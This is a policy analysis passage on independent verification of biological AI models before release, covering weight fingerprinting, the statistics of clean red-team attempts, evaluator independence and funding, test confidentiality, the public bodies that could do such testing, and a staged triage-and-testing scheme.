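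Even when verifiers confirm that data was excluded from training, the exclusion may not have had the intended effect. ESM3's developers tested this by comparing versions trained with and without worrying viral proteins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the exclusion made the model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins without unduly harming its performance on other proteins. Few teams can afford to train a model twice. The comparison also covers only unmodified versions of the model.

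### Matching the tested model to the released one

Developers often keep changing a model until they release it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions on record, and that an updated model needs a new review. Users therefore need to know whether the file they download is the one the evaluator tested.

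A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can establish this. A program runs the whole file of weights through a fixed, public calculation that produces a short string of characters (64 with SHA-256, a widely used method). The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that produces the same string.

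The evaluator calculates the fingerprint, a string of characters, from the file it tests and prints it in its report. After release, anyone can run the same calculation on the downloaded file. If the strings match, the model tested is the model released. The string doesn't reveal the weights, so the evaluator can publish it before release to keep the developer from substituting another version unnoticed.

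The evaluator has to calculate the model's fingerprint itself, because a fingerprint supplied by the developer is only another of the developer's claims. The evaluator should also fingerprint the code that runs the model, because different code can change the results.

Two model files with the same fingerprint are identical, but they may still be unsafe. A mismatch can be harmless, since storing the weights with fewer decimal places to save memory also changes the fingerprint. People who use a model through a web server never see the file, so someone would have to inspect the server for them. Each fine-tuned version has its own fingerprint, and a test of the original model doesn't cover that version.

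### What 300 clean attempts establish

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 attempts to get a harmful output from a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 4.9%, and it is lower still for any higher rate. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of attempts:

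3 ÷ 300 = 0.01, or 1%

A model that produces something harmful once in 200 attempts would still pass the test about 22% of the time, and a person who made 1,000 attempts with it could expect about five harmful outputs. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a harmful output. That may be practical when software can judge the outputs, but not when each one needs a laboratory experiment. The Evo 2 bacteriophage study was a substantial project, and it tested only 285 designs.

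The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the evaluator recognises every harmful output. Three hundred small variations on ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and ten attempts with no harmful output show only that the rate is below about 26%. If the software that checks the outputs misses half of the harmful ones, the upper limit on the rate after 300 attempts doubles to about 2%. Missing harmful outputs is a serious problem for biological AI models because nobody can reliably tell what a new sequence does by reading it.

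Above all, the 300 attempts have to represent the use that the evaluator wants to describe. Ordinary attempts don't represent those of a determined misuser, who drops what fails, builds on what works and, with open weights, can change the model itself. A misuser's success rate could be far above 1%, and no number of ordinary attempts would reveal it. To learn about misusers, an evaluator has to have a team imitate them. If the team fails, the evaluator can conclude only that people with certain skills failed after a certain amount of work, which is informative but can't be converted into a success rate.

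### What a result can support

NTI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, have set up an international group on this problem. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* distinguishes what an evaluator tests from what the result can establish.

A capability evaluation measures how well a model, or a system built around it, does specific tasks. A safeguard evaluation tests whether specific controls prevent harmful help under stated conditions, and a good result doesn't mean that the underlying model lacks the ability to give such help. An uplift study compares people who have access to an AI system with people who don't, so its result depends on who took part and what other resources they had.

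None of these measures biological risk directly. To draw a conclusion about risk, someone has to specify the attacker and how the harm would occur, then show evidence that the measured ability would remove or weaken an obstacle or make the harm worse. A higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the attacker mainly lacks materials or laboratory skill.

The group's most useful point for developers of open models is that a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test could detect that capability and the testers did enough to bring it out. Evo 2's developers could show that their mutation test was able to detect the capability, because it had worked on bacterial and human proteins.

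Data exclusion makes it harder to distinguish a model's capabilities from its safeguards. An evaluator can't switch the exclusion off, so a test of the released model's ability also tests the safeguard. To find out how durable the safeguard is, the evaluator also has to test an altered copy of the model.

The group covers general-purpose models, biological AI models and combinations of the two. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, and NTI expects them to agree on shared terms and a minimum standard for reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to make individual reports more complete, whereas this group mainly wants results from different evaluators to be comparable. A general-purpose model's score can change with how much reasoning it does before answering, and evaluators don't always report that setting.

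The group also plans to have participants use the same finding to make a release decision. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or used different thresholds. This could be valuable, because experts' ratings of the same student projects varied widely in Greene and colleagues' study. But the group will not test or certify any model, and its members may discuss only information that is already public.

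### Independence in practice

In 2024, Pannu and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a biological AI model. Most practical experience of third-party assessment since then comes from general-purpose models. Several organisations that test these models belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published its principles for applying it to biosecurity.

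SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. A biological AI model that relies on data exclusion has no unfiltered version to provide, so the closest equivalent would be permission to alter a copy.

Money is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of their assessments and does other assessments without funding from the company. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts payment that depends on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still hope that the company will invite it back. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers usually control the terms, whether they pay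 for the assessment or only agree to it.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. No single company would then pay its own evaluator, although the industry as a whole still would. Neither direct payment nor a common fund suits a university laboratory that earns no revenue from its model. Its research funder could more plausibly pay, and has less to gain from a favourable result than the laboratory does, although funders also want their projects to succeed.

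A verifier's right to publish matters as much as its funding. SecureBio controls its own analysis and, where disclosure is appropriate, publishes a report or statement alongside the company's. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions.

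Evaluators who work inside a company may find this harder. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing have already arisen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an assessment could be less credible if the developer has too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records. It suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with the company.

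Outsiders who test a company's model without an invitation may lose their access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Nobody needs permission to test an open biological AI model once its weights are public, but by then it is too late for the results to affect the release.

### Keeping tests and results confidential

A developer who sees the test questions can train a model to pass the test. If the questions concern dangerous tasks, a leak could also help someone who wants to cause harm. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues that a confidential assessment must protect the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model.

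SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks it has shared. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests so that it can notice if the tests leak, and gives developers only overall scores so that they can't train for particular tasks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, technical arrangements prevented their company from seeing the evaluator's test prompts.

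Readers still need enough information to judge the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends sharing as much as possible so that others can assess a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. SecureBio makes an exception for hazardous biological information. To identify it, SecureBio uses a published list of questions that chatbots should refuse and consults academics, civil society groups and governments.

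Evaluators can avoid part of the problem with proxy tests, which measure a related ability without producing anything dangerous. The simplest ones use data from published experiments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends turning ProteinGym, a public collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements, into a standard safety test for models that can generate sequences or structures. The evaluator would compare the model's predictions with the measurements, without making anything. Developers already use such data to show how well their models perform, so the test would add little work.

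Tests of a model's designs are harder to make safe. Evaluators could ask the model for viruses that infect only bacteria, or for proteins with a harmless function, and test these designs in an ordinary laboratory. But the results may not carry over to dangerous organisms. A model trained without data on human viruses could do well on bacterial viruses and badly on human ones, so the tests would overstate the risk of the released version. They might better indicate what the model could do after someone had trained it on the missing data.

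### Who could do the testing

Of the public bodies that test AI, Britain's AI Security Institute has the clearest plans for biological AI models. Its job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a September 2026 deadline, is for someone to evaluate specialised biological models, including those that predict structures and generate designs. The researcher would also investigate whether results on a computer hold up in experiments and whether safeguards can reliably limit dangerous abilities. The advertisement is evidence only of what the institute intends to do. The institute is getting an additional £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, but that money is for all its work.

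For now, the UK AI Biosecurity Lab looks more like a user of biological AI models than an evaluator of them. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer and apparently a reprint of the government's text, lists early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments as the lab's first tasks. Testing models for misuse isn't among them. The lab could take it on later, since Basecamp Research, a British company, will give it access to biological AI models and Google DeepMind may do the same.

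In the United States, CAISI has paid for biological threat evaluations, and its predecessor asked the public in 2024 how to assess chemical and biological AI models. Recent proposals to give CAISI a larger role focus on general-purpose models. Kalkar and colleagues describe a discussion draft of June 2026 that would make CAISI the main body licensing private organisations to assess frontier models for catastrophic risks. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* also recommends licensed private auditors for frontier models, working to federal technical standards. State audit laws such as Illinois's also target large frontier developers.

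The EU AI Office has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, to help it assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, says it will spend three years supplying existing tests, developing new ones and measuring how human experts perform on them. The contract is for frontier models, and SecureBio's existing virology test consists of questions that a DNA model couldn't answer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought advice on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be, but it was also limited to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

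Governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network has written guidance for third-party evaluators of advanced AI. Methods for reporting and repeating tests could carry over to biological AI models, but someone would still have to build the tests.

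### A workable sequence

Verification could combine these pieces in four stages, starting with triage. Most biological AI models need no outside testing, and a reviewer could clear them after reading a short description. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes closer review of models whose developers claim a worrying capability, models trained on highly sensitive data, and models trained with more than 10²³ operations. The first two criteria matter more because compute predicts risk poorly in biology. Ratings like those in the Global Risk Index could help reviewers apply those two criteria. Because triage relies on developers' descriptions, reviewers should also fully examine a random sample of the models they would otherwise clear.

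Models that don't clear triage would go to confidential testing before release. The evaluator would receive the weights on a secure machine, record their fingerprint and run a standard set of tests, starting with harmless ones. Pannu and colleagues would prioritize abilities that could contribute to pandemics or similarly widespread harm, since nobody can test for everything. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the evaluator should also test altered copies. The developer could correct factual errors in the report but not choose which findings to include.

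In the third stage, the evaluation results are used to decide whether and how the model may be released. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators shouldn't decide which risks justify intervention, so another body would have to set the thresholds, and it should do so before seeing the results. The possible outcomes are open release, managed access, a delay until the developer meets certain conditions (as Trump and colleagues propose), or no release. No authority has a general power to impose these outcomes on biological AI models. Research funders could write them into grants, and hosting sites and journals could refuse models whose developers ignored the result. If none of them acts, a developer can publish the weights even when the evaluation finds serious risks.

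Verification would require re-testing models after release. An open model's weights don't change, but people may combine it with a better AI agent, publish new data that it can use, or fine-tune a version with different abilities. Any of these could trigger a new test. A developer that runs the model on its own server can respond to the results by adding a filter or limiting access. If the weights are open, hosting sites can stop distributing new copies, DNA synthesis companies can update their screening, and the developer can treat its next model differently.

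### Costs, hazards, borders and mistakes

The cost of verification depends mostly on how many models are selected for testing. Epoch AI's database lists nearly 1,200 models from about two years. If one in 20 needed testing, evaluators would have about 60 to test, or two or three a month. Small teams could manage this with a shared set of automated tests, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests a government or another third party could provide. Laboratory tests and serious attempts to undo safeguards would cost far more, so evaluators would have to reserve them for a handful of models.

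Testing creates its own hazards. To learn whether a safeguard survives modification, an evaluator may have to produce the kind of model the safeguard was meant to prevent. The evaluator would also accumulate unreleased weights, test questions and a record of which models failed, all of which could be targets for theft. Evaluators can reduce these risks by using harmless organisms where possible, working on machines without an internet connection and deleting altered copies afterwards. For the most worrying abilities, it may be safer to restrict a model suspected of having them than to test exactly what it can do.

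Foreign developers could ignore the process. A national funder can't impose conditions on a laboratory it doesn't fund, but journals and hosting sites have users in many countries and could apply the same conditions to all of them. Evaluators can test a foreign model once its weights are public, so governments and synthesis companies can at least learn what to prepare for. Chinese and Western evaluators can compare methods through the NTI and Concordia AI group, but the group can't make a developer submit a model.

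Evaluators will also make mistakes, and false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones, so about 8% of the flagged models would be dangerous. If triage first narrowed the group to 100 models without losing any of the 10 dangerous ones, the same test would flag 9 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so half of the flagged models would be dangerous.

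The numbers are invented, but they show why a failed test should lead to a second opinion before anyone blocks a release. Developers should be able to appeal, and evaluators should publish corrections, as SecureBio has promised to do. An oversight body could also check evaluators by sending them models whose abilities it already knows, without telling them which ones. Missed dangers are harder to correct than false alarms. In both versions of the example, one in ten dangerous models passes, and if its developer publishes the weights, correcting the result later won't undo the release.
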